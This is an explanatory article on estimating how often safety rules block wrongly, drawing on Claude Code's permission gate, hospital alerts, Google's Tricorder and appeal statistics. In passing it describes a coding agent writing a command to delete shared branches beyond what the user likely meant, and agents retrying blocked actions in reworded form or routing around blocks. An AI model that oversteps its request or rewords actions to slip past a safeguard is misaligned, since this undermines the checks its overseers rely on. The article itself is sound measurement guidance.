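# Estimating how often a safety rule blocks wrongly, and deciding when to change it

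## What a false-positive rate means for a single rule

A safety rule is a condition that stops an action or holds it until a person approves it. An engineer may write the condition by hand, or a trained classifier may apply it. Organisations use such rules in software development, hospital prescribing, network security and social media moderation, and nearly all of these rules sometimes stop an acceptable action. The false-positive rate is the usual name for how often this happens. The term has one exact meaning in statistics, but people also use it for a different fraction, and the two can differ by a factor of a hundred for the same rule.

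A *block* occurs when a rule stops or holds an action. The *reviewer* is the user, operator or specialist who decides whether to allow the blocked action. A decision to allow it is an *overturn*, which hospitals call an override.

### From block to record

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, writes and runs commands on a developer's computer. The company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the permission gate that checks those commands. The gate is a classifier with more than twenty default block rules, which cover actions such as overwriting a project's history, disabling logging and sending internal data outside. In one incident, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent wrote a command to delete branches on the shared server. The gate would block that command because the user may have meant only the local copies.

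Code-analysis tools look for mistakes in source code without running it. One check at Google, described in *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, finds calls where the programmer has swapped two arguments, so that a test meant to catch missing data always passes. Some of Google's checks stop the program from building. Others appear as comments during code review, and the reviewer typically withholds approval until the programmer has dealt with them.

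Hospital software warns a doctor who prescribes two drugs that interact. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues, 2022) examines these alerts at University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium. Suppose a doctor there switches a patient from heparin injections to an anticoagulant tablet. The software searches seven days back and seven days ahead, finds both drugs and interrupts the order, even though the patient will never take them together. To continue, the doctor types a reason (for this pair, mostly "no concurrent therapy") and confirms it with a password, and the order goes through. The software logs the alert and the override, and a pharmacist can later read the reason and contact the doctor if the danger looks real. Over two years, the rule for one family of these tablets, the factor Xa inhibitors, raised 16,859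 alerts, and doctors overrode 92.4% of them.

A coding agent leaves a sparser record. For each permission decision, Anthropic logs the time, the tool's name, "accept" or "reject", and the decision's source, such as a standing setting or the user's own refusal. Many blocks never reach a person, because the agent usually finds another approach by itself. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the program falls back to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

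### Four outcomes, three rates

An action is either acceptable or harmful, and the rule either blocks it or lets it pass, so there are four possible outcomes. Suppose a rule's scope, meaning everything it checks and could block, contains 100,000 actions in one month. Of these, 400 are harmful. The rule blocks 1,000 actions, of which 720 are acceptable and 280 are harmful.

| | Acceptable | Harmful | Total |
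|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 720 (wrong blocks) | 280 (correct blocks) | 1,000 |
| Passed | 98,880 (correct passes) | 120 (misses) | 99,000 |
| Total | 99,600 | 400 | 100,000 |

A block is wrong if the action it stopped was acceptable, even if a hurried reviewer upholds the block.

Three rates follow from the table:

- The **false-positive rate** is wrong blocks divided by all acceptable actions in scope: 720 / 99,600, or about 0.72%.
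- The **wrong-block share** is wrong blocks divided by all blocks: 720 / 1,000, or 72%.
- The **miss rate** is misses divided by all harmful actions in scope: 120 / 400, or 30%.

The 0.72% and 72% figures describe the same rule in the same month, and both use the same numerator, the 720 wrong blocks. The first figure is small because nearly everything in scope is acceptable, and the second is large because the rule blocks few things and most of those are harmless. A vendor who advertises 0.72% and a user who complains that seven in ten blocks are wrong can both be correct.

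Medical papers call 1 minus the false-positive rate *specificity*, 1 minus the wrong-block share *positive predictive value*, and 1 minus the miss rate *sensitivity*. Computer scientists call positive predictive value *precision* and sensitivity *recall*. Even specialists are sometimes inconsistent about what a rate is a fraction of. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, a 2000 paper on software that detects break-ins to computer networks, defines the false alarm rate as a fraction of harmless activity, but soon afterwards refers to "a 50% false alarm rate of a total 100 alarms", which is a fraction of alarms. It therefore helps to check the denominator of any published percentage.

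### Why rare harm makes a rule look worse

Let *p* be the base rate, the fraction of actions in scope that are harmful. Let *f* be the false-positive rate and *m* the miss rate. Then

wrong-block share = *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *m*)*p*]

The odds are easier to read:

wrong blocks / correct blocks = [*f* / (1 − *m*)] × [(1 − *p*) / *p*]

The first bracket depends on how well the rule separates harmful from acceptable actions. The second depends only on the mix of actions that reach it. In the example the brackets come to about 0.0103 and 249, and their product is 2.57, or 720 wrong blocks to 280 correct ones. Now hold *f* and *m* fixed and vary the number of harmful actions:

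| Harmful actions per 100,000 | Correct blocks | Wrong blocks | Wrong-block share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 2,800 | 694 | 20% |
| 400 | 280 | 720 | 72% |
| 40 | 28 | 723 | 96% |

A team that trains its agent to attempt fewer dangerous deletions will therefore see the deletion rule's wrong-block share climb, though nobody has touched the rule. (In practice *m* may move too, if the harmful actions that remain are subtler ones.)

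Axelsson worked through a more extreme case. A small computer installation has 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. If the detector catches both but raises a false alarm on one harmless event in 1,000, the operator gets about 100 false alarms and two real ones, so only 2% of alarms are true. To make two thirds of them true, the false alarm rate has to fall to one in 100,000. Catching more intrusions helps far less. At that lower false alarm rate, 58% of alarms are still true even if the detector catches only 70% of intrusions. Axelsson assumed these inputs as plausible for such an installation.

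Skalafouris, Blanc and colleagues (2022), in *Development and retrospective evaluation of a clinical decision support system*, wrote 366 rules from the drug problems that an expert panel had found in 315 patients at Geneva University Hospitals, then ran the rules on those patients' records. The median specificity was 99.7%, a false-positive rate of 0.3%, yet 3,511 of the 4,051 alerts, or 86.7%, were false. Much of this is because the problems were rare, with the typical one occurring in a single patient. But the median also doesn't reflect the worst rules. The median rule raised one false alert, while the noisiest raised 189, and pooling all the rules gives a false-positive rate of roughly 3%. Some of the false alerts may have been correct, because an alert counted as false whenever the panel had not flagged the problem, and panels overlook things. However, the rules probably did better than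 they would on new patients, because they were tested on the patients they came from.

For the coding agent, Anthropic reports a false-positive rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls and a miss rate of 17% on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. The share of blocks that are wrong also depends on the base rate of harmful actions, which Anthropic doesn't give. By the formula, about 32% of blocks would be wrong if one action in 100 were harmful, 83% if one in 1,000 were, and 98% if one in 10,000 were. Both reported rates cover the whole gate, so they would not show whether one of its twenty-odd rules was responsible for most of the wrong blocks.

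### Which figure answers which question

The false-positive rate is the natural measure of the burden on users because it gives the chance that the rule blocks an acceptable action. In the example, that happens once in every 138 acceptable actions, so a developer whose agent takes 200 such actions a day would meet about three wrong blocks every two days. The rate doesn't measure how disruptive each block is. Anthropic argues that a wrong block in auto mode usually requires one retry, which is much less work than typing a justification and a password.

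The false-positive rate is also the easiest of the three to make look better than it is, because it depends on which actions are counted in the denominator. Claude Code allows file reads and text searches without running the classifier. Adding 900,000 such actions to the 100,000 in the example would lower the false-positive rate from 0.72% to 0.07%, but users would see the same number of blocks.

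A reviewer looking at a blocked action needs to know how likely the block is to be right, and only the wrong-block share shows this. At 72%, overturning the block is correct most of the time, and a reviewer who has learned this has less reason to look closely at the next one. Axelsson judged from studies of industrial plant operators that most people would have lost faith in an alarm by the time half its signals were false. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* reports that checks shown in code review must produce less than 10% "effective false positives", meaning warnings after which developers took no positive action, and that checks that stop the build must produce none. An effective false positive is not quite the same as a wrong block, but both are measured as a share of everything the check or rule flags. To reach a 10% wrong-block share while still catching 280 harmful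 actions, the example rule would have to cut its wrong blocks from 720 to 31, which would lower its false-positive rate to about 0.03%.

Total damage depends on how many errors the rule makes, which percentages alone don't show. If the actions in scope double to 200,000 with the same mix, the rule makes 1,440 wrong blocks and 240 misses, but all three rates stay the same.

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, publishes both a share and a count for the posts it removes. Meta's *Precision* (2025) defines precision as the share of removed items that really broke the rules, estimated by having people relabel a sample of removals. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) defines the count as the estimated number of items removed wrongly, and notes that it rises with the number of removals even when precision is stable. If precision stays at 90%, an increase from 10 million removals to 20 million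 raises the number of wrong removals from 1 million to 2 million.

Meta estimates wrong removals separately for each type of harm, in effect multiplying the number of removals by 1 minus precision, and then adds up the results. Where a category has too few samples, it uses the precision of the next broader one. Separate estimates matter because the categories differ so much in size that pooled precision can hide a bad category, just as an average over many safety rules can hide a bad rule. In a quarter, Meta acts on hundreds of millions of spam items on Facebook and fewer than 10 million items for violence and incitement. In a hypothetical case with 100 million spam removals at 98% precision and 5 million violence removals at 80%, pooled precision would be about 97%. Applying it to the violence category would give an estimate of about 143,000 wrong removals, when the actual number was 1 million.

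According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), about one removal in ten was a mistake, but mistaken removals made up fewer than one in 1,000 of all the items people produced. The second fraction is close to a false-positive rate and sounds far better, though both count the same mistakes. Precision, the share of removals that were correct, has since risen slightly, to around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). The number of false positives can also jump in a way that a quarterly average would obscure. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions a bug that more than doubled false positives for a very brief period in late 2025, in a quarter when the rate of mistakes was otherwise steady. Meta gives no precision for the days of the bug, so it is unclear whether the systems removed more items at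 the usual precision or made mistakes in a larger share of removals.

### What reviewers' decisions can reveal

Reviewers see only the actions that the rule blocks, and real reviewers will not judge all 1,000 correctly. Users of Claude Code, for example, approve 97% of permission prompts, and Anthropic suspects that many do so by reflex. Even perfect judgements would fill in only the top row of the table of outcomes, the 720 and the 280, which is enough to calculate the wrong-block share. A log can show that 99,000 actions passed, but not how many were correct passes and how many were misses, because nobody has judged them.

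This gap affects the miss rate far more than the false-positive rate. If none of the passed actions were harmful, the false-positive rate would be 0.722% and the miss rate zero. With the true figure of 120 harmful actions, they are 0.723% and 30%. If 990 were harmful, or one passed action in a hundred, they would be 0.729% and 78%. As long as harm is rare, reviewed blocks and a count of the actions in scope give a good estimate of the false-positive rate. They barely narrow down the miss rate, and estimating it takes other evidence, such as planted harmful test actions or an audit of what passed.

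Software companies face the same limit. *Long term static analysis rule quality monitoring using true negatives*, a paper from Amazon, calls precision and recall infeasible to measure on industrial code because nobody knows the full set of real faults. Companies more often measure the "fix rate", the share of warnings that lead to a code change within the same review. A low fix rate identifies a poor rule, but it doesn't distinguish false alarms from warnings that developers couldn't act on. A high fix rate can be misleading. If a rule raises only three warnings a year and developers fix all of them, its fix rate is perfect, but it may be missing nearly every fault it exists to catch.

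## Recording reviewer decisions and defining a wrong block

A reviewer's decision helps to judge a rule only if someone can later tell which rule blocked the action, what the reviewer saw and why the action went ahead. Most of this has to go into the record at the time, because few people can reconstruct a quick decision a month later.

### What to record for each block

| Field | What goes wrong without it |
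|---|---|
| Rule and version | Blocks by different rules, or by an old version of the same rule, end up in one total |
| Action, with its target | Nobody can check the decision afterwards |
| Context the reviewer saw | A later judge works from different facts |
| Decision, including "none" | An abandoned prompt passes for a judgement |
| Reason | A faulty rule and an impatient reviewer look the same |
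| Time taken | A reflex looks like a considered approval |
| Reviewer | One person's habits look like a property of the rule |
| Later outcome | Nobody learns whether an approved action did harm |

According to Anthropic, Claude Code's log doesn't include the permission rule that refused a call. When the program decides without asking anyone, it logs the source as "config", which covers project settings, the user's own allow and deny rules, company policy and the classifier. A company can therefore count its refusals but can't tell how many came from each deny rule. Newer versions also log the classifier's verdict, with separate values for a block and for a check that gave no usable answer. But a check that fails partway can still appear as a block, so a partial outage may look like a rule that has suddenly become stricter.

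The version matters because a rule can change while keeping its name. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes a rule in SonarQube, a code-analysis tool, that told the programmer to remove a private field as unused, although removing it would have broken the program. SonarQube 10.6 handles that case specially, so complaints about earlier versions are no longer evidence against the rule. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) examines 8,234 revisions to the conditions of rules that detect attacks on computer systems. About half involved an updated value, which can be as small a change as one more entry in a list of exclusions.

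Suppose an engineer revises the example rule partway through the month. The old version made 600 blocks, of which 540 were wrong, and the new version made 400, of which 180 were wrong. The wrong-block share for the month is still 72%, but it was 90% for the old version and is 45% for the new one. A team that retired the rule because of the 72% figure would be reacting mostly to errors from a version it had already replaced.

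The decision field needs more than two values. If a Claude Code user closes a permission prompt without answering, the program logs "reject", and only the source field shows that the user never chose "No". In hospital software, FHIR's *CDSHooksFeedback*, a standard format for reporting what doctors did with an alert, allows only "accepted" or "overridden", with a time and, for an override, a coded reason or a comment. *Using OverrideReason / Feedback outside suggestion* (Patterson and Raj M, 2020) discusses a service in which an alert sent no feedback if the doctor ignored it.

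Reviewers can't fully check a decision later if its context is missing. In *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022) drew 100 alerts at random from two hospitals in Riyadh to judge whether each had been reasonable. They couldn't open the patient's record for eight, which left 92. A coding agent's context disappears faster, since files and branches change within hours. The decision record should therefore hold a copy of what the reviewer saw, including the user's original request.

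Copying everything is risky because commands can contain passwords and customer data. OpenAgentLock's *False Positive Reporting Design* (2026), a plan for a permission gate on AI agents, proposes a case file for each disputed block. The file holds the rule's identifier, a trace of how the gate reached its decision, the command and path with sensitive parts removed, and hashes (short fingerprints of the data) that tie the file to the original log entry. It includes the raw event only if the user agrees. The listed contents do not include how long the reviewer took or what happened afterwards.

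Decision times and later outcomes both need careful interpretation. Claude Code can time the wait for a permission decision separately from the command, but a long wait may only mean that the user was away. A very short wait is more informative, because nobody can read a forty-line script in two seconds. Later outcomes exist only for actions that went ahead, so they can reveal a mistaken approval but not what an upheld block prevented.

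### Four reasons for an overturn

A reviewer may let a blocked action go ahead for any of four reasons, and only two of them make the block wrong.

| Reason | Example | Counts as | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule misread the action | A deletion rule fires on a command that only lists branches | Wrong block | Correct the condition, or the data it reads |
| An exception applied | The command deletes a shared branch that its owner created as a throwaway | Wrong block | Write the exception into the rule, if anyone can state it precisely |
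| The reviewer accepted a real risk | The branch holds unmerged work, and its owner decides to lose it | Correct block | Make approval quick, and settle who may give it |
| The reviewer wanted to proceed | The user approves without reading | Unknown | Change the prompt or its timing, and have someone else judge the block |

Misreadings often come from poor data or a badly chosen trigger. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a hospital alert that reminds staff to check a patient's home medicines on admission. The alert also fired when an outpatient clinician merely opened the record.

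Exceptions are harder to see because the rule works as its author intended. Alsaidan and colleagues judged separately whether an alert had followed its own rule and whether the doctor had been right to override it. All 40 of the egg-allergy alerts they assessed had followed the rule, yet 38 of the 40 overrides were appropriate. Someone who checked only whether the alerts had followed the rule would have found no problems. Some of the 38 may have been accepted risks, though, so they can't all count as wrong blocks.

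An override is an exception if the danger was absent in that case, as in the Leuven heparin example, and an accepted risk if the danger was present. A doctor who knowingly prescribes two interacting drugs and orders extra blood tests is accepting a risk, so the interruption was justified. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* looked at 496 overrides of drug-interaction alerts in primary care. Doctors chose "will monitor as recommended" in 218 of them and "will adjust dose as recommended" in 84, so in 61% of the overrides they said they would follow the alert's advice.

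A rule that holds an action so that the right person can decide has worked as intended once that person decides, whether they approve or refuse. One could argue that a competent person's approval makes the action acceptable by definition, so the block was wrong. But that would count every authorised approval against the rule, including the approvals that the rule exists to obtain.

People who override an alert often intend to deal with the matter later. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examines an alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Doctors overrode the alert 742 of the 1,243 times it fired. In 650 of those overrides, they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. Those answers are weak evidence of whether the alert was correct, but they do suggest that it came at an inconvenient time.

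Reviewers' reasons for overturning blocks change the estimate considerably. Suppose reviewers judge all 1,000 blocks in the running example and overturn 800. The *overturn rate*, overturned blocks divided by reviewed blocks, is then 80%. Reviewers report a misreading for 430 of the overturned blocks, an exception for 230 and an accepted risk for 70, and give no usable reason for the other 70. The misreadings and exceptions add up to 660 wrong blocks, and the unexplained overturns could add up to 70 more. The wrong-block share is therefore between 66% and 73%, provided the stated reasons are true and the 200 upheld blocks were correct. Without any reasons, the share could be anywhere from zero to 80%.

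Asking for a reason doesn't guarantee a useful one. Doctors in the Riyadh hospitals overrode 4.2 million alerts in two and a half years and had to pick a reason from a menu each time. The most common choice, at 43%, was "physician approved override", which only repeats that the alert was overridden. Another 38% were "no overridden reason selected". Most of the remaining options named who had looked at the alert or whose judgement it was, and none described a fault in the alert. Doctors typed their own explanation in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and about two thirds of those were meaningless strings such as "CCCC".

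Boxwala, Correa and colleagues (2025), in *Approaches to Standardizing Override Reasons for Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support*, offer a better model. They link the short labels users see to a fixed list of 28 underlying reasons, so that labels worded differently on two screens can be counted together. Without such a list, "Inaccurate allergy" at one American health system and "Allergy is erroneous" at another would look like separate problems. Several of their labels fit the reasons above. "Previously tolerated" is usually an exception, "Benefits outweigh risks" is an accepted risk, and "Not enough time" is a wish to proceed.

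A coding agent's prompt could offer a button for each of the four reasons, plus "not sure". But few people will press a button that amounts to "I didn't read this". Very short decision times and blank reasons are better signs that someone overturned a block without reading it, and it's safer to treat those overturns as unjudged than to count them for or against the rule.

### Google's Tricorder

Tricorder is the platform that produces the automated comments in Google's code reviews. Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues point out in *Tricorder* (2015) that people mean two things by "false positive". The author of a check means an incorrect report, while a developer means any report they didn't want to see. Google adopted the developer's view and defined an *effective false positive* as a report the user chooses not to act on. A correct report therefore counts as one if the developer misunderstands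 it and does nothing, but an incorrect report doesn't count if the developer makes the suggested change anyway because it makes the code easier to read.

Each comment has a "Not useful" link, which also lets the developer file a bug against the check. A code reviewer can click "Please fix" to ask the code's author to deal with the problem. If the check supplies a correction, the code's author can preview it and then click "Apply fix". From these clicks Google calculates a rate for each analyser, a program that may bundle dozens of checks:

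not-useful rate = NOT USEFUL / (NOT USEFUL + PLEASE FIX + APPLY FIX)

At 10% or more, the analyser goes on probation and its writer has to show progress. Above 25%, the Tricorder team may turn it off immediately, but the team usually helps the writer fix it. By 2018, according to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, the team was disabling analysers above 10% until their writers had improved them. One author had first chosen the 10% figure "somewhat arbitrarily". Whether a fixed threshold suits a safety rule depends on what the rule prevents.

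The system did catch faults, including one in an analyser that checks Java documentation for errors. The analyser started 2014 on probation, and its developer worked to bring its "Not useful" rate below 10%. In week 24 a new bug caused a sharp rise in "Not useful" clicks. The developer traced the bug through the click logs and bug reports, and released a fix in week 33. A yearly average would have made the rise harder to see.

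The definition counts an ignored report as an effective false positive, but the formula leaves it out of both the numerator and the denominator. Suppose developers see 100 reports, click "Not useful" on 5 and "Please fix" on 45, and click nothing on the other 50. The formula gives 5 / 50, or 10%. By the definition, the effective false-positive rate is 55% if developers ignored all 50 unclicked reports and 5% if they fixed them all.

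Sadowski and colleagues list four things that clicks fail to capture:

- Many developers fix a problem before the code reviewer sees it, so the "Please fix" count is too low.
- Many make the correction in their own editor, so the "Apply fix" count is too low as well.
- Developers may ignore a finding instead of clicking "Not useful", so a click may show only how strongly they feel.
- Some click "Not useful" by accident.

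Unrecorded fixes and accidental clicks make the rate too high, while unrecorded dismissals make it too low, and nobody knows which effect is larger. Sadowski and colleagues still found the clicks a good signal of "developer annoyance", which is a weaker claim than saying that the clicks measure error.

Tricorder produced about 93,000 findings on an average day, of which 716 received a "Please fix" click and 48 a "Not useful" click. Leaving out "Apply fix", for which there is no daily figure, the "Not useful" rate is 48 / 764, or 6.3%. But the 764 clicks cover only 0.8% of the findings. Most of the others never appeared in the review because they concerned lines that the developer hadn't changed, and Google couldn't measure how many of the displayed findings anyone read. Dividing 48 by 93,000 would therefore give a misleading false-positive rate of 0.05%.

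The rate also depends on which clicks are counted. In 2018 the daily counts were 250 "Not useful", more than 5,000 "Please fix" and roughly 3,000 "Apply fix", so "Not useful" made up about 3% of the total. Without "Apply fix", the figure is about 4.8%. In a later chapter on static analysis, Google puts the overall effective false-positive rate at just below 5%.

### Who decides what counts as wrong

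One good reason to let users define a false positive is that they know facts the rule's author doesn't, such as whether a branch is a throwaway. Their opinion also determines whether the rule has any effect, because developers ignore warnings they distrust. One Google check correctly reported that programmers were passing too many arguments to a text-formatting function, which didn't accept the placeholders they had used. About once a week, someone complained that the check was wrong. The complaints stopped after the team reworded the message. An expert who checked only the rule's logic would have found no false positives and left the message unchanged.

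Investigating complaints also reveals hidden faults. Google once let each user suppress results from particular analysers. When it removed the setting, users complained immediately, and the team discovered that a C++ style checker had been running on files in another language. The affected developers had been hiding the results instead of reporting the fault.

These arguments are weaker when someone else bears the harm. A developer who ignores a comment about untidy code will probably have to work with that code later, but one who lets an agent send a customer database to an outside service saves an hour while the customers bear the risk. If a rule blocks the transfer and the developer marks the block "not useful", the click measures only the inconvenience to the developer. Even a thousand developers clicking the same way would not show that customers had accepted the risk.

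As with the fix rate, whether people act on a warning is a poor test of whether it is true. Developers sometimes act on warnings that aren't real bugs, so *Actionable Warning Is Not Enough* (2025) tries to pick out, from the warnings developers acted on, those with a high probability of being real. Developers also leave real bugs unfixed. In a week-long exercise in 2009, Google engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings and filed bug reports for 1,746 of them, but fixed only 640. Many of the unfixed ones were real bugs that nobody thought important enough to fix. Leaving an untidy function alone is a sensible use of an engineer's time, but when a rule protects other people's data, whoever is responsible for that data should decide whether a problem is important enough to fix.

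Google uses manual review as well as clicks. Before an analyser joins Tricorder, the team runs it on existing code and checks a sample of the results, and language experts judge whether the problems matter. Decisions about a safety rule need a similar division. The user can usually best judge whether the rule misread the command. The owner of the data or system, or a security team acting for them, should decide which exceptions and risks are acceptable. User annoyance is still worth measuring, but separately from the wrong-block share. For a rule that protects only the user's own files, the two figures can reasonably be the same.

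### Counting retries and overlapping rules

An agent that meets a block may try the same thing again in slightly different words. Suppose a rule makes 100 blocks. Sixty of them stop 60 different actions, half of which are acceptable, and the other 40 stop one acceptable command that the agent keeps retrying. The rule is then wrong in 70 of 100 blocks (70%) but on 31 of 61 distinct actions (51%). The 70% reflects how often the agent ran into a wrong block, but 40 of those 70 wrong blocks come from a single command.

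Hospitals have the same difficulty. A doctor in Riyadh prescribing nine milligrams of warfarin might select several tablet strengths, and the software could then raise several duplicate-drug alerts for one decision. Duplicate-drug alerts made up almost 80% of all alerts there.

The wrong-block share should count distinct actions, and the number of repeats should be reported alongside it as a measure of burden. This requires an identifier for the task as well as for each attempt. Claude Code gives every tool call its own identifier, so a retry looks like a new action unless someone groups the calls. Two attempts count as the same action if they come from the same task and would have the same effect on the same target. If the agent first tries to delete branches on the shared server and then deletes only the local copies, those are different actions, and the change may mean that the block worked.

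Overlapping rules cause a different miscount. Suppose rule A blocks 200 actions in a month, and rule B also blocks 150 of them. Removing A frees only 50 actions, because B still blocks the rest. If B also blocks another 100 actions that A does not, removing B alone frees 100. Removing both frees 300, which is twice the sum of the separate effects.

The overlap can also reverse the case for removing a rule:

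| Actions blocked by | Acceptable | Harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 130 | 20 | 150 |
| A only | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| All of A's blocks | 140 | 60 | 200 |

Removing A would free only the 50 actions that A alone blocks, of which 10 are acceptable and 40 are harmful. A's wrong-block share of 70% measures how well its condition fits all the actions it stops, including those other rules also block, so it doesn't predict the effect of removing A.

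Calculating both requires the gate to record every rule that fired. If it stops checking at the first match, the number of blocks logged for each rule depends on the order of the rules. The log attributes 50 blocks to A if B is checked first and 200 if A is checked first, although users experience the same thing. Claude Code has a related limit, because it fills in its optional field for the classifier's rule only when the classifier names exactly one rule and that rule is built in. If A and B were built-in rules and the classifier named both whenever both applied, the field would be empty for all 150 shared blocks, and A's wrong-block share would appear to be 10 / 50, or 20%.

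The reviewer's reason should also refer to a particular rule. Suppose a command uploads a private file. Rule B correctly blocks it, and rule A also fires because it misclassifies the file's name as a deletion. The reviewer upholds the block, which by definition is correct for both rules because the action was harmful, but the record should still note that A misclassified the command. The next time a file with such a name appears in a harmless command, A will block that command wrongly.

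## Blocks that nobody reviews

Most blocks end without anyone judging them. The user gives up or a coding agent finds another route, and the log records the block but no decision on whether it was right. This is becoming the usual case for coding agents. From 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode, in which a person rarely sees a block, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. When the agent runs unattended, Claude Code ends the process after repeated blocks instead of consulting a person.

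Anyone estimating what share of a rule's blocks were wrong has review decisions on only some of the blocks, often those that somebody complained about or appealed.

### Who appeals

Let *a* be the fraction of wrong blocks that people appeal and *b* the fraction of correct blocks that they appeal. Then

wrong / correct among appealed blocks = (*a* / *b*) × (wrong / correct among all blocks)

If people appeal wrong and correct blocks at the same rate (*a* = *b*), the appeals are a fair sample of all blocks, but the rates usually differ. In the running example, where 720 blocks are wrong and 280 are correct, suppose people appeal 90 of the wrong ones (12.5%) and 10 of the correct ones (3.6%). Then 90% of appealed blocks are wrong, compared with 72% of all blocks. This happens when people appeal the clearest errors because they expect to win.

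Appeals can also understate how often a rule is wrong. A developer who can finish the job another way in a minute won't bother to contest a wrong block, while someone trying to get a customer database past the gate has a strong reason to ask again. If people appealed 5% of the wrong blocks and 20% of the correct ones, the appeals would include 36 wrong blocks and 56 correct ones, and the same rule would appear to be wrong 39% of the time.

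American health insurance is a rare case where appeals can be compared with a random sample. Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance plans within Medicare, the public programme that mainly covers older people. They require doctors to get approval before giving certain treatments, so a denial works much like a block. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that patients and doctors appealed 7.5% of denials in 2019, and that insurers reversed more than eight in ten of those appealed. Government auditors also drew a random sample of denials from the first week of June 2019 at 15 of the largest insurers. HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) reports their estimate that 1,631 of the 12,273 requests denied that week,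 or 13%, had met Medicare's coverage rules. Applying the reversal rate from appeals to all 12,273 would have given an estimate of more than 9,800.

Part of that gap arises because a reversal doesn't always mean the original denial was wrong. An insurer may reverse a denial because the doctor has since sent a missing document, even though the denial was reasonable given what was in the file at the time. KFF also counts partial reversals. But if every reversal had corrected a real error, reversals would account for about 6 of the 13 percentage points, and only about 8% of the denials that nobody appealed would have been wrong.

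The auditors also found unnoticed errors. One insurer's software had picked the wrong taxpayer number for a physical therapy provider and refused a $108 payment. The insurer discovered the fault after the auditors asked for the file, and said it might have affected 163 other payment requests. A provider may not think $108 is worth disputing, so a fault that causes many small losses can last longer than one that causes a few large ones.

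Appeal rates also distort comparisons between rules. In 2022, traditional Medicare, the version that the government runs itself, required prior approval for three groups of services:

| Service | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulance transport | 19.6% | 26.3% |
| Certain hospital outpatient services | 6.6% | 22.2% |
| Certain medical equipment | 1.5% | 63.9% |

The 63.9% figure for equipment decisions is the worst in the table, but it covers only the one denial in 67 that was appealed. The equipment rules may be worse than the others, or people may have appealed only when they had a very strong case, and the table doesn't show which.

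### The widest possible range

Suppose that people appeal 100 of the example rule's 1,000 blocks, that reviewers find 90 of those wrong, and that nothing else is known. If all 900 unappealed blocks were correct, the wrong-block share would be 90 / 1,000, or 9%. If all 900 were wrong, it would be 990 / 1,000, or 99%. In general, with *w* blocks found wrong, *u* blocks unreviewed and *N* blocks in all,

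*w* / *N* ≤ wrong-block share ≤ (*w* + *u*) / *N*

This range holds whatever people's reasons for appealing, as long as the decisions on appealed blocks are right. Its width always equals the share of blocks that nobody reviewed, here 90 percentage points.

Published figures produce ranges just as wide. In 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers denied 4.1 million requests. People appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the denials that were appealed. The share of mistaken denials could be from about 9% to 98%. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, with 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals. If each ban counts as a block and the reversals are matched to that period's bans, the share of wrong bans is between 0.4% and 97%.

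Those figures also show why a trend in appeals is hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports 1.1 million bans, 36,000 appeals and 1,500 reversals for the second half of 2024. Afterwards, the share of bans appealed rose only from 3.3% to 3.5%, but the share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 4% to 11%. This could be because more bans were mistaken, the staff handling appeals became more lenient, or different people appealed.

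The range can be narrowed by assuming that unappealed blocks are no more likely to be wrong than appealed ones. In the running example, this lowers the ceiling from 99% to 90%. The Medicare Advantage audit supports the assumption for insurance denials. The assumption would be risky for a rule whose wrong blocks are easy to work around, since people would rarely appeal those.

### Auditing a random sample

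Reviewing a random sample of the unappealed blocks narrows the estimate far more than collecting more appeals. Suppose a team picks 90 of the 900 at random, gives each a careful independent review, and finds that 63 (70%) were wrong. That suggests about 630 of the 900 were wrong. Adding the 90 wrong blocks found through appeals gives 720, or 72% of all blocks, with a 95% interval of about 64% to 80%. The 90 reviews have reduced a 90-point range to 16 points, while 90 more appeals would have reduced the guaranteed range by only nine points.

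The team must not simply add the two groups together. That would give 153 wrong blocks out of 190, or 81%, because appealed blocks make up more than half of the reviews but only a tenth of the blocks. The general method is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which two statisticians published in 1952. Each reviewed block counts in inverse proportion to its chance of review:

estimated wrong-block share = (1 / *N*) × Σ (*yᵢ* / *πᵢ*)

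The sum runs over the reviewed blocks, where *yᵢ* is 1 if block *i* was wrong and 0 if it was correct, and *πᵢ* is the probability that the team would select it. The team reviews every appealed block, so those have *π* = 1 and count once. An unappealed block has *π* = 0.1, so it counts as ten blocks if it is selected. Over many possible samples, the overestimates and underestimates cancel out. The estimate is (90 / 1 + 63 / 0.1) / 1,000, or 72%.

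The formula works only if every block has a known, nonzero chance of being selected. If the gate's log drops all blocks from unattended sessions, *π* is zero for those blocks and no weighting can recover them. Meta's estimate of how many of its removals were correct has a gap of this kind, since it covers most but not all enforcement actions on Facebook and Instagram.

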